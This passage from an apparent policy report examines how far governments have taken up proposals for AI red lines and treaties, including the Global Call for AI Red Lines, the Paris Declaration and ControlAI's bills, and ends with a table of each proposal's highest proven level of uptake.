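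The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter of September 2025, called for governments to reach an agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. They had not done so by early December. Neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration contains a red line. The capability thresholds in the Call for Control would lead states to hold a meeting but would not require developers to stop, as a red line would. The Paris signatories described weapons and loss of control as risks to reduce, without listing anything that developers must never build.

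The Paris Declaration also lists the initiatives that led up to it, but the red lines letter isn't among them. Officials may still have read the letter, but its omission is notable because the declaration mentions the Call for Control, the G7, the Security Council and commitments that companies made in Seoul.

Governments have some red lines, but the main examples, such as Biden and Xi's promise about nuclear weapons, are older than the letter. The EU has banned certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, since February 2025. Both examples show that officials can accept narrow prohibitions.

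### The highest proven level of uptake

The table covers the five treaty proposals and three other texts from outside government. It includes only links that a document or named official supports, or that campaigners themselves report.

| Proposal | Highest proven level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| TAISC | None | Bengio signed the accompanying letter in 2023, but before he joined the UN's scientific panel |
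| Compute cap treaty | None | Miotti's organisation wrote Sobel's bill, which is a separate text without a FLOP limit |
| CIGI framework convention | None | Singapore suggested the same type of treaty without citing the plan |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | None | The Paris Declaration also relies on evaluations, but does not mention the treaty or require a pause |
| MIRI draft | Request | MIRI reports that members of Congress asked for proposals before it published the draft; the similar definition in the Sanders–Casar bill is suggestive |
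| ControlAI's British bill | Bill | Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026; the government declined to support it |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement | Signatures | 13 named lawmakers, one of them on behalf of the Bloc Québécois MPs |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | Signatures | Political leaders signed it as individuals; governments reached no agreement by early December 2026 |
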